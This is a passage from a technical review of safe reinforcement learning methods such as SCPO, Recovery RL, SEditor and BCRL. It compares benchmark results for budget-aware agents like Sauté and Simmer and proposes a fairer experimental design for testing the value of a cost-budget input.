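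The prediction also depends on what the agent does afterwards. In the ten-step task with random costs, an agent with five steps left and no accumulated cost will incur 2.5 more on average, while one with an accumulated cost of 5 will stop and incur none. When the policy responds to the remaining budget, a critic that predicts the policy's own future cost therefore also needs z as an input.

A designer can avoid this by training the critic to predict the average cost the agent would still incur if it did everything it could to avoid cost from the next step onwards. In the ten-step task, that is 0.5 for paying and 0 for waiting, whatever the agent has already spent. The rule then allows the agent to pay as long as it has at least one unit left, which is the best policy under a hard limit. The rule works here only because costs come in whole units. With half a unit left, it would still allow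 a payment that has an even chance of exceeding the budget.

### How SCPO scales down unsafe rewards

Safety critic policy optimisation (SCPO) uses both past and predicted cost. Mhamed and Gu give the policy the ratio of accumulated cost to budget, clipped at slightly above 1. With a budget of 25, an accumulated cost of 10 becomes 0.4, while 30 and 60 produce the same input. They clip the ratio because they want the agent to behave the same way however far it has exceeded the budget.

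The critic estimates the probability p that the episode will stay within the budget after a given action. PPO then trains on the reward r × pᵏ, where a larger exponent k reduces risky rewards more. With k = 1, a reward of 10 counts as 7 if the episode has a 70% chance of staying within the budget. Mhamed and Gu prove that, for k = 1, the expected total of these reduced rewards is the same as if every episode over the budget earned nothing.

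That may not be enough to deter the agent. In their three-state example, one action earns 200 but exceeds the budget half the time, and the other earns 20 and is always safe. (These rewards reproduce the advantages listed in the paper.) An action's advantage is its value minus the average value under the current policy, which here chooses each action half the time. The risky action's advantage is therefore half the difference between the two scaled rewards, or 100 × 0.5ᵏ − 10:

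| Exponent k | Scaled reward of the risky action | Reward of the safe action | Advantage of the risky action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 20 | 90 |
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 50 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 25 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 20 | −3.75 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 20 | −9.6 |
| Infinite | 0 | 20 | −10 |

The agent's preference flips at k = 4, but this is still far from a hard limit. At k = 4, the agent will accept up to a 44% chance of exceeding the budget if the risky reward is ten times the safe one, and up to about 10% if it is 1.5 times the safe one.

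With an infinite exponent k, only completely safe actions have any value. Mhamed and Gu prove that the best policy is then safe, if a safe policy exists. In another of their examples, even the safer action has only a 70% chance of staying within the budget. The riskier action has an advantage of 3.84 at k = 4 and −0.18 at k = 8. With an infinite k, both actions are worth zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. The right exponent therefore depends on the task, and their experiments use values from 2 to 5.

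Scaling would make a negative reward less bad for risky actions, so SCPO adds a constant b to make all rewards positive. This constant also affects how cautious the agent is. Suppose the risky reward is 0.1, the safe one is 0.01 and k = 4. Without b, the agent accepts up to a 44% risk, as before. With b = 1, the rewards become 1.1 and 1.01, and the agent accepts up to about 2%.

Another difficulty is that each policy update treats the critic's estimates as fixed. At the last step of the ten-step task with random costs, when the accumulated cost is already 5, paying is worth 0.5ᵏ, which is positive for every finite k, and waiting is worth 0. The update therefore makes the agent more likely to pay, even though half of these episodes will then exceed the budget. The critic will later lower its estimates for the earlier steps, but the update doesn't attribute that loss to the last payment. Adding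 a constant happens to help here, because with b = 1 and k = 4, waiting is worth 1 and paying only 0.125.

SCPO also needs a way to learn when almost every action leads to a violation, since all the scaled rewards are then close to zero. The full training reward is

r × pᵏ − β(1 − pᵏ)c,

where c is the immediate cost and β is a fixed weight. When p is near zero, this becomes −βc, so the agent first learns to reduce cost. On CartSafe, a task in which an untrained policy nearly always violates the limit, SCPO quickly found a safe policy while improving its return. Mhamed and Gu say that the Lagrangian method is a special case with k = 0, but in this formula the cost term also disappears at k = 0, leaving only the ordinary reward.

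### SCPO's test of the cost input

In the main experiments, a simulated ball circles, runs, reaches goals or gathers objects. Mhamed and Gu compared SCPO with CPO, Lagrangian TRPO and two other constrained methods, using four random seeds. Final returns were similar on most tasks, although SCPO did much better at gathering. Its cost was lower and varied less during training, and fell below the limit sooner. SCPO differs from these baselines in its reward and base algorithm as well as its input, so this comparison doesn't show whether the record of past cost caused the improvement.

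In an ablation, Mhamed and Gu trained two policies with the same settings, one with the cost ratio as an input and one without it. The task rewards speed but adds a cost of 1 whenever the ball moves faster than 2.5. The policy with the ratio learned faster, though both reached a similar return. It accelerated and then held a steady speed, while the other accelerated and later slowed down. Mhamed and Gu suggest that the policy without the ratio anticipated a violation but couldn't identify which states were risky.

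The returns may be similar for the same reason as in Sauté RL's pendulum swing-up ablation. When the task is to run in one direction, the plain policy can use the ball's position as a rough substitute for its accumulated cost.

This is weak evidence for a general benefit because it comes from one task with one set of hyperparameters. The task is SafetyBallRun according to the text, but SafetyBallCircle according to the captions of both graphs. The captions are probably wrong, since the speed limit of 2.5 matches the paper's description of SafetyBallRun.

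### Recovery RL: handing over control

SCPO trains a single policy both to pursue reward and to avoid cost. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) splits these jobs between two policies. A task policy learns only from reward, using SAC. A safety critic estimates the risk of a future violation, and a recovery policy learns to minimise this risk. At each step, the task policy proposes an action. If the critic's estimate for that action is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

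The critic estimates a discounted probability of violation. The estimate equals 1 if the current state is a violation, and otherwise γ times the expected estimate at the next step. With γ = 0.9, a violation that is certain to happen in ten steps gets an estimate of about 0.35. That would trigger the recovery policy at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.4, so whoever chooses the threshold has to take the discount into account.

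None of these networks receives past cost as an input. It would add no information, because every episode ends at the first violation and accumulated cost is always zero while the agent is still acting.

Learning about danger from scratch would require many violations, so Thananjeyan and colleagues first train the critic and recovery policy on recorded examples. For the navigation tasks, they collected these examples by deliberately steering the agent into obstacles. All three networks then continue to learn while the agent practises the task.

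When the recovery policy overrides the task policy, Recovery RL stores the action the task policy proposed, together with the actual outcome. Suppose the task policy proposes driving forward, but the recovery policy turns left instead. Recovery RL then trains the task policy as if driving forward in that state caused the left turn. If the training data recorded only the left turn, the task policy would never learn what happens when it proposes driving forward, and it might keep proposing it.

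Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods on six simulated tasks by the ratio of successes to violations over all of training, adding 1 to both counts to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times as high as that of the next best method. It was 3 times as high in a test where a surgical research robot had to reach a target without touching obstacles, although this test used only three runs per method.

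The baselines often completed the task about as many times as Recovery RL but with many more violations, so the difference in the ratio of successes to violations often came mainly from violations. One baseline, SQRL, uses the same kind of critic to reject risky actions but has no recovery policy. Every method that had a safety critic learned from the same recorded violations, and Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned each one for this ratio. The comparison therefore supports using a separate recovery policy, not just giving the agent more information about danger.

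Their ablations show which parts matter most:

- Without training on recorded examples first, performance was much worse. Stopping further updates to the critic and recovery policy during the task did less harm.
- Without the relabelled actions, the agent rarely completed the task.
- On a task that involved removing a block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded steps worked well, although the main experiments used 20,000. Performance dropped sharply with fewer than 1,000.

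The recovery policy can also be the weak point. Most violations happened after it had taken over, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy hadn't escaped it. In the two block tasks, a recovery policy that planned with a learned model of the environment did well, while one trained without a model did much worse.

### SEditor: changing the proposed action

Handing over control is an all-or-nothing decision. Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, let the second policy make small corrections instead. In their method, SEditor, a utility policy proposes an action and an editor policy adds an adjustment. If each part of an action can range from −1 to 1, the final action is

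proposal + 2 × adjustment,

clipped to the same range. A proposal of 0.8 and an adjustment of −0.1 give 0.6. Doubling the adjustment allows the editor to turn any proposal into any other action, while an adjustment of zero leaves the proposal alone. This suits tasks in which most proposals are already safe.

The utility policy learns to maximise the predicted reward of the edited action. The editor learns to reduce predicted future cost, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, while losing as little predicted reward as possible. Suppose an adjustment lowers predicted cost from 1.0 to 0.2 and predicted reward from 10 to 8. With a multiplier of 3, the weighted cost reduction is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, which exceeds the reward loss of 2, so the adjustment improves the editor's objective. An increase in predicted reward does not improve that objective.

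The editor receives the state and the proposal, but neither policy receives past cost. The constraint limits violations to a long-run average of one per 2,000 steps, so in theory a memoryless policy is enough. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so an agent that meets the constraint will usually have an accumulated cost of zero, and including that cost in its state would rarely add information.

The experiments covered 12 Safety Gym tasks and two car-racing tasks, with nine seeds for each method. To combine reward and safety into one score, Yu, Xu and Zhang divided each method's reward or success rate by that of unconstrained SAC. If a method's violation rate was above the target, they also multiplied the result by the target rate divided by the actual rate. A method that performs as well as unconstrained SAC but has ten times the target violation rate therefore scores 0.1.

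| Method | PointGoal1 | CarPush2 | Racing with obstacles | Average of all 14 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, unconstrained | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| FOCOPS | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Lagrangian SAC, double-size policy | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| SEditor | 1.00 | 1.49 | 0.57 | 1.10 |

Lagrangian SAC is the fairest comparison, because doubling the size of its policy gives it about as much capacity as SEditor's two policies. SEditor scored much higher on 7 of the 12 Safety Gym tasks and about the same on the other 5. On four of the tasks with the car robot, SEditor had up to 200 times fewer violations than unconstrained SAC by the end of training, with similar success rates. PPO and FOCOPS scored low partly because they learn more slowly, since they can't reuse experience from earlier policies.

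Splitting the policy also seems to help with exploration. On one map, Yu, Xu and Zhang traced the paths of partly trained agents. Lagrangian SAC soon learned to avoid obstacles but stayed in a small area and took some time to find the goal. SEditor quickly explored the gaps between obstacles, because the editor redirected unsafe actions so the agent could keep moving.

Agents did worse on the Safety Gym tasks when the editor replaced the proposal entirely instead of adding to it. Penalising the size of the adjustment, rather than the resulting loss of reward, made little difference on Safety Gym but greatly reduced returns in racing, where a small turn of the wheel can have a large effect on a car's future reward.

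These results aren't directly comparable with other Safety Gym scores because Yu, Xu and Zhang gave the robots a more precise distance sensor, with 64 directions instead of 16. The original sensor left blind spots that made such a low violation rate unrealistic. Violations sometimes rose above the target during training.

### Giving the prediction to the policy

A policy can also receive a prediction of cost as an input. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) presents SRPL, which trains a separate network on the agent's experience to predict how many steps remain before the next cost. The network outputs probabilities for different numbers of steps, and the policy receives them alongside the ordinary state. This gives the policy more useful detail than a single risk score, because a 50% chance of a collision in the next two steps calls for a different response from the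 same chance of a collision twenty steps from now.

In SRPL's experiments, the added features improved task performance and reduced violations during training. But these features don't describe the budget, so a policy with a limit on total cost in each episode would still need its accumulated cost.

### Dividing a budget between possible outcomes

The rule that compares predicted cost with remaining budget can let an agent exceed the limit even when the limit applies only to the average. Suppose an agent has 2 units left and considers an action with no immediate cost. The action is equally likely to lead to a safe area, where the agent can avoid all further cost, or a dangerous area, where it can't avoid a cost of 4. The lowest possible average cost is 2, so the action passes. In the dangerous area, no action passes, because the agent will incur a cost of at least 4 and has only 2 units left.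 In the safe area, the rule still allows the agent to incur a cost of 2. If it does, the average cost is (4 + 2)/2 = 3, which is over the limit.

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, fix this by replacing the exact remaining budget with a "soft" budget. Write V(s) for the lowest average future cost from state s, and Q(s, a) for the same quantity after taking action a in that state. If the soft budget is δ, then after a step to state s′ it becomes

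δ′ = V(s′) + (δ − Q(s, a))/γ.

The agent thus receives enough budget to cover the unavoidable cost from its new state, plus whatever was left after subtracting the cost predicted for its last action. In the example, with γ = 1, the soft budget becomes 4 in the dangerous area and 0 in the safe one. The average cost is then 2, and the agent always has at least one permitted action. In a deterministic environment, the formula reduces to ordinary budget tracking, the update that Sauté RL uses.

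Brahmanage and Kumar prove that if some policy can meet the expected-cost constraint, any policy that follows the rule with a soft budget also meets it. Their proof assumes exact values of V and Q, and it doesn't guarantee that individual episodes stay within the limit. In the ten-step task with random costs, the agent can always avoid cost by waiting, so V is 0, and Q is 0.5 for a payment. Each payment therefore lowers the soft budget by 0.5, whether or not it incurs a cost. An agent that starts with a soft budget of 5 can pay at all ten steps, which meets the limit on average but exceeds it in some episodes.

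In this task, the soft budget tracks the expected cost of the agent's choices, not past cost. It therefore suits a limit on average cost but not a limit on the cost of each episode.

The soft budget can also be too strict. Suppose the agent in the earlier example starts with 3 units instead of 2. The formula adds the spare unit to both outcomes, giving budgets of 1 in the safe area and 5 in the dangerous one. A policy that spends 2 in the safe area and only the unavoidable 4 in the dangerous one would also average 3, but the rule forbids it. If spending earns much more reward in the safe area, the agent earns less than it could within the same average.

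*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. It extends the state with an allowance for future risk, and a shield restricts the agent to choices that respect this allowance. If an action leads to two states with equal probability and the current allowance is 5%, the allowances in those states might be 2% and 8%, which average 5%. The method guarantees that the agent respects the limit during and after training, which Recovery RL and SEditor can't do. But it requires knowing in advance the transition probabilities that affect safety.

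### Learning the rule from recorded data

Brahmanage and Kumar's full method, BCRL, learns from a fixed set of recorded steps without trying out new actions. This suits tasks such as steering ships, where practising on real traffic would be dangerous. It has three stages:

1. Train a cost critic on the recordings to estimate the lowest achievable future cost, ignoring reward.
2. Attach a random budget to each recorded step, no lower than the critic's prediction for that action, and calculate the next budget.
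3. Train a policy to maximise reward on these enlarged states with a standard algorithm for recorded data.

If the critic predicts a cost of 1.4 for a recorded action, the rule allows that action to appear in training with a budget of 2 or 10, but not 1. Every recorded step can be used for training, because every action is acceptable at some budget. A single policy also covers the whole range of budgets.

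The separate critic makes training simpler. In a Lagrangian method, the policy, its predicted cost and the multiplier all change together. BCRL's critic estimates the lowest possible cost, which doesn't depend on the policy, so its target stays fixed as the policy changes. But BCRL doesn't check the rule when the agent acts, and relies instead on the policy staying close to the training examples, which contain only permitted actions.

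Brahmanage and Kumar tested BCRL on 38 standard tasks, with three seeds and three cost limits for each. The table gives the average reward and cost for each group of tasks. Rewards are normalised, and a cost of 1 equals the limit. CAPS and LSPC are other methods that can adapt to different limits after training.

| Task group | BCRL reward / cost | CAPS reward / cost | LSPC reward / cost | Constrained Decision Transformer reward / cost |
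|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym (21 tasks) | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.36 / 0.76 | 0.34 / 1.10 | 0.54 / 1.06 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8 tasks) | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.60 / 1.01 | 0.68 / 1.04 |
| MetaDrive driving (9 tasks) | 0.69 / 0.81 | 0.38 / 0.54 | 0.74 / 1.24 | 0.42 / 0.80 |

BCRL kept its average cost within the limit on all 38 tasks and earned the highest reward of the safe methods on 16. Its advantage over CAPS is clear in driving but very small in the other two groups. Individual results varied widely. On PointButton1, for example, the cost averaged 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some runs or episodes must have gone well over the limit.

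The driving results use the exact remaining budget because those tasks are deterministic, while the other results use the soft budget. Brahmanage and Kumar also tested each version on the other tasks, and both versions met the average limit throughout, despite the flaw in exact tracking. In driving, the soft budget reduced the reward from 0.69 to 0.48, but on Safety Gym the rewards were close, at 0.38 with the soft budget and 0.36 with the exact one. None of the reported tests hides the budget from the policy, so they can't separate the benefit of that input from the benefit of the critic.

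BCRL's safety also depended on its settings, including one that controls how close the critic's estimate comes to the lowest cost in the recordings rather than the average. On BallRun, the chosen value of 0.2 gave a cost of 0.07, but raising it to 0.3 and 0.4 gave costs of 3.09 and 3.79, more than three times the limit. On DroneRun, the same changes made the agent safer but reduced its reward from 0.58 to 0.16 and then to about zero. In a separate test, stopping the critic's training early raised violations only slightly, so what the critic estimates seems to matter more than training it to the end.

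The most realistic test used about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait. The agent had to reach its destination while avoiding close encounters, defined as coming within 555 metres of another vessel. BCRL reached the destination in 88% of episodes, compared with 73% for CAPS and 23% for LSPC. Its ship was in a close encounter 26% of the time, compared with 30% for the human captains, 23% for CAPS and 17% for LSPC.

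BCRL's improvement over the captains is modest, since its result varied by about 3 percentage points between the three training runs. The captains also reached their destination every time. The other ships in the simulation repeated their recorded routes, so they couldn't respond to the agent as real ships would.

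## Benchmark runs of PPO and TRPO with a budget input

Much of the evidence for Sauté RL and Simmer comes from their inventors, but other researchers have since run both methods as baselines on tasks and settings they chose themselves. In these runs, the budget-aware agents usually kept their average cost within the limit on tasks that involve running in a straight line. On navigation tasks, they often met the limit by giving up most of the reward, and sometimes they still exceeded it.

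### OmniSafe's 14 tasks

The widest comparison is OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, which covers 14 tasks from the benchmark described in *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). In the six velocity tasks, a simulated body such as a four-legged ant earns more reward the faster it moves, but must stay within a speed limit. In the eight navigation tasks, a Point or Car robot either visits a series of goal positions (Goal) or touches a series of highlighted buttons (Button). Cost can come from entering hazardous areas, disturbing fragile vases or running into moving objects called gremlins.

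OmniSafe trained every algorithm for 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25, using five random seeds. Each cell gives the average return, then the average cost:

| Algorithm | Ant velocity | Walker2d velocity | PointGoal1 | CarGoal1 | PointButton1 | CarButton1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,978 / 958 | 6,240 / 903 | 25.4 / 55.7 | 33.4 / 58.1 | 27.0 / 152.5 | 17.5 / 374.0 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 3,262 / 12.1 | 2,982 / 13.5 | 13.0 / 25.8 | 13.3 / 21.7 | 4.6 / 20.8 | 0.3 / 55.5 |
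| Sauté PPO | 2,979 / 16.8 | 2,411 / 18.9 | 7.1 / 20.0 | 7.1 / 21.7 | −1.5 / 22.6 | −1.7 / 51.9 |
| Simmer PPO | 2,945 / 16.2 | 3,188 / 17.1 | 8.3 / 25.3 | 8.5 / 19.0 | −2.0 / 12.8 | −0.6 / 49.1 |
| TRPO | 6,027 / 933 | 6,097 / 914 | 27.2 / 45.9 | 36.6 / 55.6 | 30.6 / 134.4 | 22.0 / 343.2 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 3,042 / 19.5 | 3,207 / 15.0 | 18.5 / 23.0 | 27.0 / 26.8 | 6.9 / 31.2 | −0.4 / 37.5 |
| Sauté TRPO | 2,508 / 8.0 | 2,549 / 13.2 | 16.2 / 29.9 | 16.7 / 23.6 | −3.1 / 9.0 | −2.0 / 6.2 |
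| Simmer TRPO | 3,019 / 16.5 | 3,157 / 17.1 | 11.6 / 30.0 | 15.1 / 23.2 | −1.4 / 2.1 | −1.2 / 17.3 |
| CPO | 3,099 / 14.1 | 2,075 / 21.9 | 20.5 / 28.8 | 25.5 / 43.3 | 4.0 / 40.0 | 0.8 / 37.9 |

All four budget-aware versions met the limit on all six velocity tasks. Their costs also varied much less than those of the Lagrangian versions. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, Sauté PPO's cost was 17.9 with a standard deviation of 1.3, while Lagrangian PPO's was 14.0 with a standard deviation of 19.3.

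Sauté PPO and Simmer TRPO each met the limit on six of the eight navigation tasks, Sauté TRPO on five and Simmer PPO on four. Lagrangian PPO met it on three, Lagrangian TRPO on two and CPO on none. These counts slightly overstate the advantage of the budget-aware versions, because Lagrangian methods aim for an average cost of exactly 25, and three of Lagrangian TRPO's six misses were by less than 2 units.

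Greater safety came with much lower returns. In 31 of 32 comparisons on navigation tasks, the budget-aware version had a lower return than the Lagrangian version of the same algorithm. On the four Button tasks, every budget-aware version had a negative return, so an average cost of 2.1 on PointButton1 mostly means that the robot wasn't pressing buttons. Sauté PPO and Simmer PPO also went well over the cost limit on both CarButton tasks, and Sauté TRPO had a cost of 74.6 and a return of −2.6 on CarButton2.

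### Stopping the episode instead

OmniSafe also tested versions of PPO and TRPO that end an episode once its cost reaches the limit but leave the agent's observations unchanged. These versions resemble Sauté RL with a penalty of zero and z hidden from the agent, since in both cases the agent receives no more reward after using up its budget.

On all eight navigation tasks, these agents earned more reward than the Sauté version of the same algorithm. For example, PPO with early termination earned 7.5 on PointButton1 at an average cost of 24.3. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the termination rule caps cost whatever the agent does. On several Button tasks the average cost was exactly 25, with a standard deviation of zero, so the agents kept going until the rule stopped them. This behavior is acceptable only where somebody can safely switch the agent off. Still, the result makes it harder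 to attribute much benefit to the budget input on these tasks.

The velocity tasks can't show much benefit from the budget input either, because using the whole budget adds little reward. On Ant, unconstrained PPO earns about 6 reward per step and Sauté PPO about 3. A budget of 25 allows about 25 steps of speeding in a 1,000-step episode, which would add roughly 75 reward, or 2.5% of the return. That is less than the standard deviation of Sauté PPO's return, which was 94. TRPO with early termination used almost none of the budget on this task and earned 3,053, slightly more than Simmer TRPO.

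### Sauté as a baseline in TraCeS

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) studies agents that know neither the cost function nor the limit and must learn from labels that mark an episode, or part of one, as acceptable or not. It includes Sauté TRPO as a reference method that knows the true cost. Sauté TRPO met the limit of 25 on 9 of 12 tasks, compared with 7 for Lagrangian PPO and 11 for PID-Lagrangian PPO. PID-Lagrangian PPO also earned more reward than Sauté TRPO on 11 tasks and about the same on the other. These two agents differ in their base algorithm as well as in how they handle cost, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

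Four of the tasks also appear in OmniSafe's benchmark, with the same limit and number of training steps. Low and colleagues built their method on OmniSafe's code and used eight seeds, so the results should roughly agree:

| Velocity task | Sauté TRPO, OmniSafe | Sauté TRPO, Low and colleagues | Lagrangian PPO, OmniSafe | Lagrangian PPO, Low and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,508 / 8.0 | 3,102 / 17.0 | 3,262 / 12.1 | 3,313 / 14.4 |
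| HalfCheetah | 2,522 / 7.6 | 2,449 / 16.7 | 2,946 / 3.4 | 3,008 / 2.1 |
| Hopper | 1,368 / 10.4 | 1,358 / 16.3 | 962 / 14.0 | 1,046 / 29.1 |
| Walker2d | 2,549 / 13.2 | 2,139 / 18.1 | 2,982 / 13.5 | 2,682 / 10.3 |

Lagrangian PPO's results on Ant and HalfCheetah are close in the two sets of runs, but Sauté TRPO's cost on both tasks is more than twice as high in one set as in the other. Chance can't explain this, because the standard deviations of those costs are all 1.0 or less. The two groups probably used different settings for the wrapper, such as its discount or penalty. On Ant, the difference in Sauté TRPO's return between the two sets of runs is larger than the difference between Sauté TRPO and Lagrangian TRPO in OmniSafe's table.

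### A new benchmark and an old problem with discounting

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for Sauté PPO. CRAX is a suite of eight simulated robot tasks, each with three difficulty levels. It runs on graphics processors, which made training fast enough for 500 million steps with ten seeds. The limit was again 25. Sauté PPO met it on 38% of tasks at the easiest level, 25% at the middle level and 12% at the hardest, compared with 88%, 100% and 100% for Lagrangian PPO.

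These scores don't belong in a table with OmniSafe's, because Tomilin and colleagues deliberately made the navigation tasks harder than the originals and warn that the absolute scores aren't comparable.

The failures look like a consequence of discounting rather than of the budget input. CRAX's wrapper discounts cost by 0.99 per step, but the benchmark measures undiscounted cost. If the wrapper compares discounted cost with the full budget of 25, an agent can incur 0.25 per step indefinitely without running out. The next table estimates the discounted cost of unconstrained PPO at the easiest level, assuming that episodes run to full length and cost is spread evenly:

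| Task | PPO's cost | Estimated discounted cost | Sauté PPO's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 45.0 | 4.5 | 46.0 |
| Point Goal | 100.4 | 10.0 | 94.0 |
| Point Push | 227.7 | 11.4 | 244.3 |
| Spider Lift | 59.5 | 11.8 | 49.8 |
| Reacher Reach | 84.8 | 36.7 | 6.2 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 1,153.0 | 57.7 | 480.5 |

Sauté PPO cut cost substantially only on the two tasks where PPO's discounted cost is above 25. On Humanoid Velocity, its own cost of 480.5 over 2,000 steps has a discounted value of about 24, just within the budget. (On the two tasks not shown, even unconstrained PPO stays below 25.)

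The tests of other settings fit this explanation. On Point Goal, a discount of 0.95 gave a cost of 99.8, while 0.999 lowered the cost to 0.2 but also the return to −0.6. Raising the penalty from 1 to 20 at the original discount reduced cost to 12.2 and return to −11.2. None of the five settings tried on this task produced a useful agent within the limit. None of them used undiscounted tracking, which Sootla and colleagues used throughout and Moghimi and Ávila Pires found to work much better.

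### Why none of this isolates the input

Sauté PPO differs from Lagrangian PPO in both its observations and its reward, because a flat penalty replaces the multiplier. The penalty alone could explain the negative returns on Button. Simmer also changes the budget during training. Simmer and Sauté both receive z, so comparing them gives some idea of what the schedule adds. On OmniSafe's navigation tasks, the returns of their PPO versions never differed by more than 1.5.

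Average cost is also the wrong measure for a method designed to keep every episode within budget. Sauté PPO's cost on PointGoal2 averaged 14.1, below the limit of 25, but its standard deviation was 30.2. If every result had been between 0 and 25, the standard deviation could not have been much above 12, so some results must have been well over the limit. The same reasoning applies to three more of the six navigation tasks on which Sauté PPO met the limit on average.

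OmniSafe's *Case Study* plots the costs of individual training episodes on four tasks, which is closer to the right measure. Sauté PPO had less extreme costs than Lagrangian PPO, and more of its episodes stayed below the limit. However, the plots leave out points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which could include the worst accidents. PID-Lagrangian PPO also reduced the extremes, even though it has no budget input.

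The ablation by Moghimi and Ávila Pires is still the closest thing to a test that isolates the effect of z, but it used a form of SAC rather than PPO or TRPO. Under a limit on average cost, agents with and without z performed similarly, with occasional gains from including it. This held on other navigation tasks and on velocity tasks at several budgets, much as it did on CarGoal1.

TraCeS could have provided another test. A small recurrent network estimates whether the agent has already broken the limit, and the policy receives the network's learned summary of the episode so far. Low and colleagues vary the network's labels and training, but don't report how the policy performs without the summary.

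### What a fair comparison would look like

A fair test would keep the algorithm, code and reward fixed and vary only the extra input:

| Extra input | What it tests |
|---|---|
| None | The standard agent |
| Time step | The value of a clock |
| Time step and another episode's z at that step | Whether an extra number affects training even when it says nothing about this episode |
| Time step and z | The value of knowing past cost |
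| Time step and indicator buckets | The effect of the encoding |

Each agent should train once with a penalty for exceeding the budget in an episode and once with a Lagrangian penalty. In theory, the budget input z should clearly help in the first case when costs are random, and help little or not at all in the second. The Lagrangian runs should use the same range of fixed multipliers for every agent, because an adaptive multiplier would settle at different values for different agents and so change their rewards.

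The tasks must also meet three conditions: unconstrained agents exceed the cost limit, costs are hard to predict from the time and position, and spending the budget well earns a noticeable amount of reward. The velocity tasks don't meet the third condition.

Every version also needs the same tuning effort. In CRAX, lowering PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the return of Lagrangian PPO on Point Push from 25.3 to 81.2 with almost no change in cost. A researcher who tuned only the new method could easily mistake a gain like that for an effect of the budget input. Using too few seeds can lead to the same mistake. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% on either side of the mean with three seeds and 22% with five. On Reacher Reach, Sauté PPO had a return of 176.6 in their main runs, the highest of any safe method, but 24.8 in three other runs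 with the same settings.

The main result should be the share of episodes over budget, reported next to return. *SB-TRPO* (2025) similarly reports the probability that an episode is safe. On its Car Goal task, that probability was 45% for Lagrangian PPO and 82% for CPO, but CPO's reward was negative, so both safety and reward need to be reported. With 100 test episodes for each of ten seeds, a 5% violation rate would have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points if all the episodes were independent. Episodes from the same trained policy are not independent, so the rate for each seed should be reported as well.

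Researchers could also test agents they have already trained, which takes much less compute. They could put an agent in the same position several times, overwrite z with a different value each time, and see whether its actions change. If it acts the same way with 90% of its budget left as with 10%, it isn't using the input.
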